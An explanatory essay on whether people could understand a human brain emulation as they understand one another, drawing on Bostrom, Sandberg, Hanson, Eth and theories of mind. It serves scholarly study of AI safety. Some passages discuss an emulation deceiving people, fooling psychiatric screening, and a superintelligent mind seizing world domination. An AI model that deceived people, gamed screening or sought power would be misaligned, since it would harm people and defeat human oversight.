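# Whether people could understand an emulation of a human brain as they understand one another

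## What a brain emulation is, and what it would mean to understand one

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's components and causal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human brain. Some writers argue that people would find an emulated human easier to understand than a mind designed from scratch, because it would think and act as humans do, and people have had a lifetime's practice with humans. Whether this argument holds depends a good deal on what "emulation" and "understand" mean, and people use both words loosely.

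### From a brain to a running model

Brains do most of their signalling through neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along thin branches. Where a branch meets another neuron, there is usually a synapse, a junction through which a spike makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, puts the human total at 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. A living animal's connectome goes out of date because of plasticity, the lasting change in connections between neurons on which learning and memory depend. Synapses grow stronger or weaker over minutes and hours, and new ones form and old ones disappear over days and weeks.

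*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes three steps for turning a brain into a program. First, technicians scan the brain, which destroys it. They preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin sections, and image each section finely enough to show single synapses. Software then turns the images into a model by following each neuron from section to section, finding the synapses, sorting the cells into types, and estimating the values needed to simulate each cell, such as the strength of its connections. Finally, a computer runs the model, updating every simulated neuron from moment to moment, with a simulated body and surroundings so that the emulation has something to perceive and act on.

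Much of the doubt concerns translating a scan into a model. A scan of dead tissue shows its structure at one moment, but a model also needs the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change over time. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, denied that its white paper, from which the 2008 document grew, was a roadmap. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he objected that the paper dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and passed over "system identification", the problem of working out what an unknown component does with its inputs. The problem is still open, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists inferring function from structure among the things nobody yet knows how to do.

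### Emulation, simulation and brain-inspired AI

A simulation, in Sandberg and Bostrom's usage, copies a system's outward results, while an emulation copies the inner causes as well. They give the difference a mathematical form. Describe the brain by a state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f under inputs I, and which produces outputs O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

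A second system has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Every state of the brain then has a counterpart in the emulation, and the same dynamics lead from each state to the next.

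An emulation probably cannot reproduce a brain's behavior exactly. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which a tiny initial error grows until the copy diverges from the original. But living brains work despite noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker test, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy might then do things the original did not, but only things the original could well have done.

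Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions well enough to write convincing new passages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, it will most likely make up something plausible, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the trace in the copied brain, or report that it had none. This difference matters to anyone hoping to understand an emulation as they understand a person, because the diary model and the emulation could be hard to tell apart on familiar topics but diverge on new ones, where predictions are most useful.

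Brain-inspired AI borrows some principles of the brain without copying any actual brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons compares today's language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or muscle. Schons, a physician who led the 2025 report, does not count language models as brain models of any kind. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of two parts of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an AI that took only a few key insights from the brain might be very unlike a person.

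The popular term "digital twin" does not distinguish emulations from simulations. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a digital twin of the human brain, an AI model that the team plans to train on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, as The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported. Part of the data will come from functional MRI, which measures blood oxygenation and flow. Zanichelli and colleagues exclude this method for emulation because it cannot resolve individual neurons or spikes. The Stanford model will be a simulation in the sense above, however well it predicts brain scans.

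### How faithful a copy

Fidelity is how closely an emulation matches the original brain, at a stated level of detail and over a stated time. Both qualifications matter because a model could reproduce a brain's sleep rhythms but get its decisions wrong, or get its decisions right for a minute but diverge from the original by evening. Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the possible achievements in brain emulation in a hierarchy.

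| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list, joined object by object |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic activity typical of the species, such as a sleeping or a waking state |
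| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain's than to any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a job; in the limit, people who know the original cannot tell the two apart |
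| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A copy that counts as a continuation of the original person |

The first three rows are milestones toward emulation and do not emulate anything themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom largely set aside levels 6a to 6c because they considered them poorly understood and hard to test. They also thought it unclear how these levels relate to levels 4 and 5.

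The step from level 4 to level 5 matters for understanding, though. People could at best understand a species-generic emulation as they understand strangers, whereas an individual emulation would be a particular person, with friends who already knew its habits. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough.

Level 6a combines two tests of very different strength, so it is a less suitable standard for the argument than it looks. One test is deceiving a person's old friends, which is hard. The other is doing a job, which is easier, and a system could manage it without being much like a person. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions, as one possible result of a low-fidelity copy, an upload that can do some human tasks but is alien in other regards. Success at work would therefore be weak evidence that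 people could understand an emulation as they understand a colleague.

The 2008 roadmap ranks eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be modelled, from modules for whole mental functions down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought emulation would require a level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Any such answer assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that the brain's behaviour above some scale does not depend on the finer detail below it, much as a computer's logic does not depend on the exact currents in its circuits. They accept that if the brain has no such cut-off, whole-brain emulation is infeasible.

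The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues sets a single minimum standard rather than a series of levels. A "minimal brain emulation" must cover nearly all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses, distinguish types of cell, treat each neuron at least as a point that sums its inputs and fires, and run at the timescale of spikes. The report's full text defines "nearly all" as 90 per cent of the neurons, while its website gives 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume. A model can meet this standard and still be a poor likeness of the brain. The report treats faithfulness separately, as something researchers measure by comparing the model's predictions with a biological reference.

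That summary of the minimum does not mention plasticity, although the report grades models on it and Schons, writing alone, includes it among the things any viable emulation must have. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explains why it matters. Most demonstrations so far hold the connections fixed. A human emulation of that sort might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories. The memo compares an emulation whose connections change by slightly wrong rules to a person after long-term exposure to a drug. It would be recognisably similar to the original person, but with altered learning, emotional regulation and personality. People might understand such a copy quite well and still mistake it for the original person.

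### Three senses of "understand"

Suppose a friend turns down a well-paid job in another city.

Everyday understanding means explaining and predicting what someone does from their beliefs, wants and feelings. For example, a friend might turn down a job in another town because she wants to stay near her ill father and believes the employer would expect her in the office every day. Knowing this, we can make sense of her refusal and guess that she would accept the same job in her own town.

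Understanding someone from the inside means grasping what their situation is like for them. A person can fully follow the friend's reasons and still have no sense of what it was like to want the job, and to feel guilty for wanting it, while making her father's dinner. Someone who once gave up a job for a parent may have that sense, or may only think they do.

Mechanistic understanding means knowing how a system's parts produce its behaviour, well enough to predict the effect of changing them. Here it would mean tracing the refusal to activity in particular circuits of the friend's brain and predicting which changes to her synapses would have led her to accept.

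People understand one another better in some of these ways than in others. Everyday understanding is good enough for sharing a house or running a firm, though it fails often enough that old friends still surprise each other. Understanding from the inside is harder to rate because nobody can directly compare their own feelings with another person's, but it is presumably better between people who have lived through similar things. Mechanistic understanding of a human decision barely exists. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes research on brain emulation, describes a planned $100,000 grand prize for the first true demonstration that someone can read a non-trivial memory from static brain data such as a connectome. Even that would fall far short of explaining a decision, such as why someone declined a job.

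Emulating a brain would not automatically explain how it works. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan relies on copying the brain without understanding it as a whole. The builders need to know the parts, the connections and the local rules of change, and the behaviour emerges from those even if no one can explain how. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that some understanding of the higher levels would be necessary in practice, if only to test the model. But they think it entirely possible to know the components fully without understanding how they produce intelligence or consciousness. The friend's emulation might also turn down the job, and its makers might have a record of every synapse but no better explanation than the friend's own.

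Understanding an emulation from the inside presupposes that it has experiences. It has them only if it reaches level 6b, and a system could in principle behave just as the friend does without reaching that level. Someone who tried to understand such a system's guilt would then predict its behaviour correctly by imagining a feeling it did not have.

### The claim as an argument

The claim that an emulation would be as understandable as a person comes to this:

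1. A faithful emulation behaves like the brain it copies.
2. People's ways of understanding humans work on whatever behaves like a human for the same inner reasons.
3. So people could understand an emulation about as well as they understand a person.

The phrase "for the same inner reasons" excludes the diary model, which can sound like its subject even though nothing in it corresponds to the subject's memories. The argument can use this phrase only because the definition of emulation requires more than matching behaviour.

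Read strictly, the first premise is close to true by definition, because it assumes the copy is faithful. It is uncertain whether anyone can build a faithful copy, in how much detail it would match the original, and how long it would stay faithful. Models of animal brains provide the most direct evidence, because researchers can check them against the living animal. Clinical observations of people whose brains have changed through injury or illness also give some idea of how far a brain can change before others stop recognising the person.

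The second premise is about the observers, so neuroscience won't settle it. It depends on how people understand other minds, for instance whether they use their own mind as a model or apply general knowledge about how people behave, and on whether either method works for a mind that runs on a computer. Studies of how people judge artificial minds are relevant because a method that works on humans is of little use here if people won't apply it to a machine, or if they apply it to every machine that talks. Thought experiments cover circumstances that no human has been in. For example, if the friend's emulation existed in a thousand copies, "she turned down the job" might no longer have a clear meaning.

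"About as well as they understand a person" is a relative standard, and a modest one. Experiments on how accurately people read one another show how high it is. The lower it is, the easier the claim is to satisfy and the less reassuring it is. In the mechanistic sense, the standard is easy to meet because people understand so little about each other's brains. People might even understand an emulation better than a person in this sense, since its makers could record everything and rerun a decision with one thing changed. Attempts to explain systems for which researchers already have a complete record are the best available guide to how much that would help.

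All of this evidence is indirect. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the largest piece of one mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex. Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, places a functional digital twin of the human brain about twenty years away. Until a human emulation exists, nobody can run the obvious test of offering the friend and her emulation the same job and seeing whether people who know her can predict both answers equally well.

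## The case that an emulation would be understood as a person is

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether people who worry about AI should promote brain emulation as a less risky alternative. He lists three "putative advantages", all of which he goes on to doubt: an emulation's "performance characteristics would be better understood than those of AI", it would inherit human motives, and it would bring a slower takeoff, meaning a slower climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

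Bostrom finds the point about understanding plausible, because people have long experience of what human intelligence does well and badly, and when he wrote they had none of human-level AI. But that experience is of unmodified minds, and the owners of an emulation would want to make it smarter. Knowing what an emulation can do today is different from knowing how it will respond to such changes. Programmers could, at least in principle, design an AI so that people understood both its current abilities and how it would respond to changes. So Bostrom thinks an emulation may be more predictable than a generic AI at the same stage of development, but he doubts that it would stay more predictable under modification than an AI from competent programmers who cared about safety.

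Bostrom calls it "far from guaranteed" that an emulation would inherit its template's motives. Capturing what a person values might take a very faithful copy. Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, adds that it might take a more faithful copy than useful work would. Bostrom also sees no clear reason to expect a slower takeoff, though emulation uses computers less efficiently than AI can, which might leave less spare computing power for a sudden jump. Grace doubts even this limited argument for a slower takeoff and suspects that progress in emulation could be unusually abrupt.

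Someone would still build AI after emulations arrived, so a world that got emulations first would face two dangerous transitions. Bostrom concludes that only people who are quite pessimistic about ordinary humans managing the arrival of AI should favor this path. He did not think the case for emulation was conclusive, though later writers usually credit him with it.

### What people would understand

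Bostrom's phrase "performance characteristics" covers only abilities and limits, such as being good with faces and bad at multiplying long numbers. Someone could know all of these about a colleague and still have no idea why she turned down a job.

Later restatements claim more. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways that neuroscience might make AI safer, calls the advantage "mutual understanding". It argues that because emulations derive from humans, people should be able to reason about them with the same empathy and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want) that they use on each other. This is everyday understanding, with some understanding from the inside. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile of brain emulation, says that emulations could be "more interpretable" than other human-level AI. AI researchers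 mostly use "interpretable" to refer to mechanistic understanding, but the only reason the profile gives is our huge experience of human intelligence, from which people have learned very little about mechanisms.

Bostrom expects little mechanistic understanding of emulations. Elsewhere in the book he says that control methods requiring a detailed understanding of an AI's algorithms do not apply to emulations, because their builders may lack that understanding. He suggests that the builders might instead adjust an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs, learning by experiment what each one does. Psychiatrists already work somewhat like this with real drugs, and nobody takes it as a sign that they understand the brain. The argument must therefore be judged as a claim about everyday understanding.

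"Mutual" also adds a claim that Bostrom's version lacks, since Mineault and colleagues expect emulations to be able to reason about people too. This ability would help the two sides cooperate, but it would equally help an emulation that wanted to deceive someone, because a good liar needs to know what the listener will believe.

Mineault and colleagues say it is easy to find flaws in each of the three advantages, and they name one for each. People may be unable to reason about a mind that runs much faster than their own. Human motives include aggression and the pursuit of power. Coarse simulations might speed up work on the next generation, which would make the takeoff faster. Their version of the last advantage is that the arrival of emulations would be easier to forecast, because scanning brains takes enormous investment in equipment. Bostrom treats this early warning as a separate point.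 The warning would give psychologists and lawmakers time to prepare, but it wouldn't make the emulation easier to understand. A slow takeoff might help a little more, by giving people longer to get used to each version before the next one replaced it.

### Known, but perhaps not controllable

Three years before the book appeared, Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg defended a similar view on a futurist mailing list, writing that a transition driven by uploads (emulated people) looked more survivable than one driven by AI. Richard Loosemore, another member of the list, concluded the opposite. He argued that designers could potentially control an AI's motivation, whereas the motivation of an unmodified uploaded human was completely uncontrollable.

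Sandberg (2011), replying in a thread titled *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, wrote that control would require designers to recognise a safe motivation and then build it in correctly. Sandberg thought that recognising one had turned out to be much harder than most people expected. It means starting from an incomplete list of acceptable behaviours and working back to a motivation that would produce all of them, without misbehaving in situations nobody has imagined. Building it in is difficult for more ordinary reasons, including competition between firms and programmers' error rates. Human motivation, and so an emulation's, is "messy and unreliable, but also a fairly known factor".

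Sandberg based his case as much on institutions as on psychology. Societies already use methods such as policing and markets to get unreliable humans to work together, and he expected the same methods to work on emulations. This assumes that no single emulation could quickly become too powerful to police. Sandberg thought that unlikely because the brain's architecture is messy and expensive to run, so an emulation's owners could easily speed it up or copy it but would be slow to make it more intelligent. He allowed that huge numbers of copies of one person might be an exception.

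To some extent, Loosemore and Sandberg were addressing different questions. Loosemore was concerned with whether anyone could set a mind's motives, and Sandberg with whether anyone could foresee what it would do. A parent can often foresee what a teenager will do but be unable to change it. Loosemore could therefore be right about control even if emulations were easier to understand than designed minds. But to choose a safe motivation, designers must know what it will lead to, which is already a good deal of understanding. If they had that understanding, the designed mind might be both better understood and better controlled than any human, a possibility Bostrom raises against his own first advantage.

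The word "unmodified" also matters in Loosemore's claim. An emulation is software, so its owners could change its motives more easily than anyone can change a living person's. Each change would also make its mind less familiar, and an emulation is a "known factor," in Sandberg's phrase, only because its mind is familiar.

Both men compared emulations with an AI whose motivation someone had designed. That comparison is now dated, because nobody designs the motives of a large language model in that sense. According to Mineault and colleagues, these models learn by imitating human behaviour, and developers then fine-tune them. Bostrom's remark that people have no experience of human-level AI is also out of date, because language models now match or beat people at many tasks and their users have had years to learn how they behave.

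### Applying social science to emulated people

The economist Robin Hanson relied on the familiarity of emulations more heavily than anyone else in this literature. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy in which emulations do nearly all the work. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) describes Hanson's method as applying well-accepted academic science, including economics, sociology and psychology, to this imagined world. Because emulations are copies of people, what researchers have learned about people should also apply to them, which an economist could not assume of an alien mind.

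The method yields fairly specific predictions. According to Hanson, employers would copy the most profitable workers, so most emulations would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. On weaker evidence, he also expects them to be more trustworthy and law-abiding.

These predictions are about populations, though, and can be right even if individuals remain baffling. Insurers know roughly how many drivers will crash next year without knowing which ones. Hanson's own predictions also give some reason to doubt the method. Social scientists drew their findings from ordinary people in ordinary circumstances, but he predicts that employers will select emulations heavily for profit and "tweak" their minds. The more employers do this, the less emulations will resemble the people the social scientists studied.

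A critic writing for Econlib (2016) complains that Hanson makes people out to be too changeable. Hanson warns readers to expect their descendants to "seem quite strange", as their ancestors would if readers really knew them. The critic replies that human nature looks largely constant, and that Shakespeare's characters seem more credible than those in modern fiction. If people have remained understandable through centuries of social change, the case for understanding emulations is stronger. But Shakespeare is fairly weak evidence for this, because he wrote his characters for an audience to follow, and the plays that later audiences could not follow have mostly dropped out of the repertoire. People also had biological brains throughout those centuries, whereas an emulation would run on a computer.

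### Understanding someone is different from trusting them

Bostrom writes that humans "can be untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel", but these traits don't make them hard to understand. People have a good grasp of cruelty and ambition, and a rival's attempt to get promoted may be easy to predict. An emulation could be just as easy to understand as the person it was copied from and still be dangerous in ways that everyone expected. Choosing a good person to copy would help only to a limited extent. Mineault and colleagues consider copying someone exemplary, such as Gandhi, and point out that a replica may behave in unintended ways if it gets physical details wrong or has different experiences; even identical twins can lead very different lives.

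Understanding offers some idea of what to guard against. The police and markets that Sandberg mentions work because people know roughly what others want and fear. Eth suggests that psychologists and psychiatrists could also use their knowledge to screen an emulation for antisocial tendencies, whereas no comparable body of knowledge exists for an AI built from scratch.

Screening is sensible, but it cannot independently support the argument. Clinicians developed their tests on biological people, and an emulation's answer means the same thing as a person's only if both give it for the same inner reasons, which is what the argument set out to show. Clinicians also have trouble with patients who know what a healthy answer sounds like, and an emulation with a human's grasp of other people would know this too. Eth expects the first emulations to be more ethical than average anyway, because people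 would rather upload someone better than themselves than someone worse. He concedes that if Hanson's economy arrived, selection for profit would probably outweigh this effect.

Bostrom's most awkward example for this view is a virtuous person "transplanted into radically alien circumstances", made superhumanly intelligent and offered a chance at world domination. He says it may be hard to predict what that person would do. The original person would be just as hard to predict if they could be put in the same position, so the difficulty doesn't come from inaccurate copying. The emulation would still be as understandable as a person, but that would no longer be very reassuring, because people's skill at reading one another comes from circumstances that humans have actually been in.

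### Easier to understand than what?

Some of these writers claim that an emulation would be easier to understand than other AI, and some need it to be about as easy to understand as a person. Neither claim implies the other. Suppose that a woman's friends can predict 70 per cent of her choices in some test. If they predict 50 per cent of her emulation's choices and 40 per cent of a rival AI's, the emulation is easier to understand than the AI but harder than the woman. If they predict 70 per cent of the emulation's choices and 95 per cent of those of an AI designed to be transparent, the emulation is as understandable as a person and still the worse option. (The figures are invented.)

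Bostrom compares emulations with AI, and so do Mineault and colleagues, who answer the flaws they list by saying that simulations need only be *relatively* safer than the alternatives. This is a good reply, because showing that people would sometimes misread an emulation does not show that they would understand anything else better. But it makes the claim depend on the alternatives, so evidence about emulations alone could never establish it. An advantage over the AI that people imagined in 2014 might not hold against the AI of 2026, or against the AI that exists when emulations arrive.

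Much of the comparison's appeal comes from another passage of *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom considers the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem about as different as possible, but only because our sense of difference comes from knowing humans. Among all possible minds, the two are nearly identical. An emulation would fall in the same tiny region of possible minds, and an arbitrary AI most likely would not. But an AI trained on human writing is hardly an arbitrary one. People also badly misjudge their spouses and business partners, whose minds are in that region too, so being close in Bostrom's sense does not guarantee much understanding.

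Sandberg and Hanson need something closer to the claim that an emulation would be understood as a person is. Laws, markets and the findings of social science have so far applied only to people. If emulations were merely less strange than other AI, that would not be a reason to expect these to apply to emulations too. Offering the friend and her emulation the same job would test the claim about persons without a comparison to other AI.

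### Copies that fall short

The argument so far assumes a faithful emulation. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for a general audience, does not expect faithful emulations to come first. A good enough process could in principle preserve all of a person's beliefs, desires and personality. But he thinks the technology would probably produce a "distorted human-ish mind" before it got that far. Even earlier, the research would probably spill over into brain-inspired AI, which he and others call neuromorphic. On this account, the earlier a system arrived, the less the argument would apply to it.

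| | What its builders copy | Where its motives come from | How far experience of humans helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful emulation | One brain's parts and dynamics | The person copied | A great deal, in circumstances humans know |
| Crude emulation | The same with errors or gaps, or an average of many brains | The people copied, with unknown distortions | Unevenly, and observers may not know where it fails |
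| Brain-inspired AI | Some principles of how brains work | Its developers and its training | Little, unless it also has human drives |

A crude emulation is a problem for the argument because its errors may not be spread evenly. A copy might keep a person's vocabulary and manners but lose most of her patience, or her fear of heights. People who talked to it would find it familiar, so they would have less reason to be careful than with a wholly strange machine. They would predict its behavior confidently and be wrong the first time a decision depended on the missing trait.

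In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) present a philosophical scenario about how humans might mistreat a crude emulation. They do not offer it as a forecast. A company builds "Emma" from brain scans of thousands of volunteers, setting many of her parameters to the average across their brains. At first her processing is so incoherent that it would be a stretch to credit her with any beliefs or desires. The engineers adjust her by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she resembles a person who is dreaming or psychotic, and after roughly another million, she thinks coherently.

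People could not understand the early Emma in the everyday way, because she has no beliefs or desires. The later Emma thinks coherently, but her builders got her there by adjusting her until she worked, so there is no single human original to compare her with. Schons also expects that researchers will have to pool many brains to make the first human emulations, which makes averaging more plausible.

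Eth is less worried about errors. He argues that the brain tolerates small disturbances, so an emulation with minor mistakes might turn out fine, whereas nobody has reason to expect this of an AI built from scratch. Both views could be right about errors of different sizes, and nobody yet knows which errors a human mind would tolerate.

Eth also graphs expected safety against similarity to the human brain. One line slopes down, because more brain-like systems are messier and harder to align with whatever values their makers choose. Another curves up, because a system very close to a human brain has human values built in. Together they form a J, with AI designed from scratch moderately safe, brain-inspired AI in the dip, and faithful emulation highest. The curve summarises an argument and has no data behind it. It also concerns safety rather than understanding, though understanding might well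 follow a similar curve, with people most confidently misreading the part-human minds in the middle. Eth places an emulation of a generic human brain between brain-inspired AI and faithful emulation, which is discouraging for a mind like Emma's.

Some writers have nevertheless hoped to extend the argument to brain-inspired AI. *Minds Like Ours* summarizes a talk by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, beginning with the common warning against anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to nonhuman things. An AI engineered from first principles would pursue its goals in ways that are hard to predict and therefore hard to control. Shanahan proposes making the AI human-like instead, most obviously by basing its architecture on the brain's. If this worked, it would no longer be a mistake to understand the machine as a person.

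*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports a similar proposal by Jilk and colleagues, who favour brain-inspired designs because people could use their extensive knowledge of human drives to anticipate dangers and plan the system's training. The review calls such suggestions controversial. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky object that even an exact emulation might behave less morally than the original, since its surroundings and abilities would be so different. They add that a brain-inspired system could be worse, because it might lack the safeguards that an exact copy would keep. Jilk and colleagues answer that it will probably be hard to prove anything about any kind of advanced AI. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether mathematical guarantees will ever deserve more confidence than people could have in an emulation or a brain-inspired system.

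The answer from Jilk and colleagues lowers the standard for the rivals, but it does not show that knowledge of human drives would apply to a machine that shares only some of the brain's architecture. Steven Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like-AI safety*, gives a reason to think it would not. He divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives. Programmers could imitate the learning part and attach it to any drives they liked. They might include curiosity but leave out the drive to be kind to one's friends, or add a drive no animal has had, such as one to predict stock prices correctly. Byrnes therefore expects brain-like AI to have radically non-human motives unless people work to prevent it. Such a system might learn and remember much as people do, but anyone who inferred its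 motives from their own would be wrong.

Developers could try to copy the human drives as well. But Shanahan cautioned that a machine human enough to feel empathy might also be able to suffer, and he asked whether anyone really wants to make one.

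## Theories of how people understand minds, applied to an emulation

The case for emulations holds only if people's ways of understanding humans would also work on anything that behaves like a human for the same inner reasons. Whether they would depends on how people predict one another's behavior, for example that a friend will turn down a job. Philosophers and psychologists have disagreed about this since the 1980s, and their theories imply different answers for an emulation.

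### Using one's own mind as a model

In *Folk Psychology*, Stich and Nichols (1992) use the example of an aeroplane to explain simulation theory, which they reject. An engineer can predict how a new plane will behave by calculating from aerodynamic theory or by watching a model in a wind tunnel. According to simulation theory, people predict one another by something like the wind-tunnel method, using their own minds as the model.

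An observer predicts what the friend will do by taking their own decision-making "off-line", or disconnecting it from action. They feed it pretend beliefs and wants in place of their own and let it reach a decision. Robert Gordon, who proposed the theory in 1986, wrote that the system then "makes up its mind", but the result is an expectation about the friend rather than an action by the observer. The observer has to know something about the friend's situation but needs no general knowledge of how people's minds work.

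An observer can predict what a friend will do by feeding guesses about the friend's beliefs and wants into the observer's own decision process. Nichols, Stich and colleagues point out in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* that such a prediction can go wrong in only two straightforward ways: the observer's process differs from the friend's, or the observer has fed in the wrong beliefs or wants.

A faithful emulation decides by the same process as the brain it copies, so an observer's mind is as good a model of the emulation as it was of the original person. The observer's assumptions about the inputs to that process, such as the emulation's beliefs, are less reliable. Suppose the friend's emulation runs on a computer in her home town and gets the same offer of a job in another city. The observer remembers that she wants to stay near her ill father, assumes she believes the job would take her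 away from him, and predicts that she will refuse. The emulation accepts. It still wants to be near him, but it can visit him only by video, which works the same from any city, and moving would only mean that the program ran in a different building. A short conversation would be enough to correct the observer's mistake about that belief, and their own decision process would then give the right answer.

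Other inputs are harder to correct because the observer can state them but not easily pretend to have them. Someone might know that an emulation never gets hungry and still expect it to want to stop for lunch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) explains why simulation theorists expect such mistakes. To simulate someone different, an observer must set aside their own states, which takes effort, and any state they fail to set aside affects the prediction. People already assume too readily that others know what they know. An observer simulating an emulation would have more to set aside, including most of the bodily states of an ordinary day.

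Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, now thinks that the brain by default uses the same facts to interpret other people's actions as it does to plan its own, so observers mostly don't start from other people's beliefs. If a woman steps around a puddle, the observer explains this by the puddle, and considers her beliefs only if she walks straight into it. This saves effort, and Gordon suggests that it worked well in the small groups in which people lived for most of their history, whose members agreed about what was dangerous or worth having. It needs extensive correction with people from distant cultures. An emulation that controlled a robot in the observer's street would share the observer's surroundings, but one that lived in a virtual town would have different surroundings, so the observer would have to correct almost everything.

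### Applying a theory of people

Theory-theory is the view that people understand each other by applying generalisations about minds, mostly without being aware of them. One is that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Another is that people see what is in front of them if their eyes are working and the conditions are good.

Neither of these mentions neurons, so both could apply to an emulation. But generalisations that people learned from humans may contain assumptions about human bodies that nobody has had reason to notice. If an emulation watched a room through four ceiling cameras, it could see things behind its simulated face, and visitors who made signs to each other behind its back would be wrong to assume it couldn't see them.

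How quickly visitors would correct their mistakes depends on where their theory of mind comes from. Some psychologists, such as Alison Gopnik, think that children build it as scientists do, by testing hypotheses and revising them. If so, adults could presumably revise it again for emulations. Others think that much of it is innate, in which case visitors might keep making signs even if they knew all about the cameras.

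The emulation's advantage over other AI also looks more temporary under theory-theory than under simulation theory. If people can learn generalisations about humans, they can learn them about a designed mind too, as users of language models have begun to do. They would only start out knowing more about the emulation. Under simulation theory the advantage lasts, because no amount of experience with an alien mind would make the observer's own mind a good model of it.

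Nichols and colleagues tried to decide between the two theories with an experiment on lottery tickets. They gave 15 people a ticket for a $30 prize and let another 15 choose one of three. About five minutes later, they asked everyone how much they would sell the ticket back for. People who had been given a ticket asked for $1.60 on average, and people who had chosen one asked for $6.29, though all the tickets had the same chance of winning. Separate groups, 77 people in all, watched a video of someone either receiving or choosing a ticket and predicted that person's price. After the researchers discarded guesses above $15, the average predictions were $3.47 for a received ticket and $4.62 for a chosen one, which was not a statistically significant difference.

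D\* should have been close to D, since the observers came from the same population as the ticket holders. The inputs should also have been close, since the observers had watched the whole procedure. Nichols and colleagues therefore concluded that the observers were using a theory that contained nothing about the effect of choosing. They could think of no plausible way for a simulation theorist to explain the result. However, watching someone choose a ticket may not produce the same state as choosing one, in which case the inputs were wrong after all. The experiment is therefore evidence against simulation theory, but it isn't conclusive.

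The dispute over the tickets makes little difference for an emulation. A faithful copy of one of the ticket holders would also want more for a ticket it had chosen, and observers would fail to foresee this for the same reason they failed with the original ticket holders. In this respect, people would understand the emulation as poorly as they understand one another.

Most theorists now expect some mixture of the two accounts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though nobody has established how much each contributes. Jane Heal, who introduced simulation theory in the same year as Gordon, proposed a mixture that restricts simulation to steps that make sense as reasoning, such as deciding to phone a restaurant because one wants sushi and believes the restaurant sells it. An observer cannot work out how a drug will affect someone by imagining having taken it, and has to know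 what the drug does.

The emulation whose connections change by slightly wrong rules is a similar case. It might become irritable every afternoon for no reason that anyone could work out by imagining themselves in its place, so observers would have to learn this as a fact about the emulation. Its friends could still follow its reasoning in the mornings, and would probably keep looking for reasons for its irritability in the afternoons.

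### Treating it as rational

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its position, and what it ought to want, given its purposes, and then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. People can expect a chess program to protect its queen, for example, without knowing its code or thinking as it does. When this method fails, they can base their predictions on how its makers designed it to work or, as a last resort, on the physics of its parts.

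The method should work on an emulation about as well as it works on a person. It would also fail in the same places, such as when someone asks four times as much for a ticket because they picked it themselves, which a rational agent would not do. But the method gives no reason to think an emulation would be easier to understand than other kinds of AI. A machine that pursued one clear goal without lapses would be easier to predict this way than any human or emulation. Dennett's account therefore supports the claim that Sandberg and Hanson need, that an emulation would be about as understandable as a person, but it does not support Bostrom's comparison with AI.

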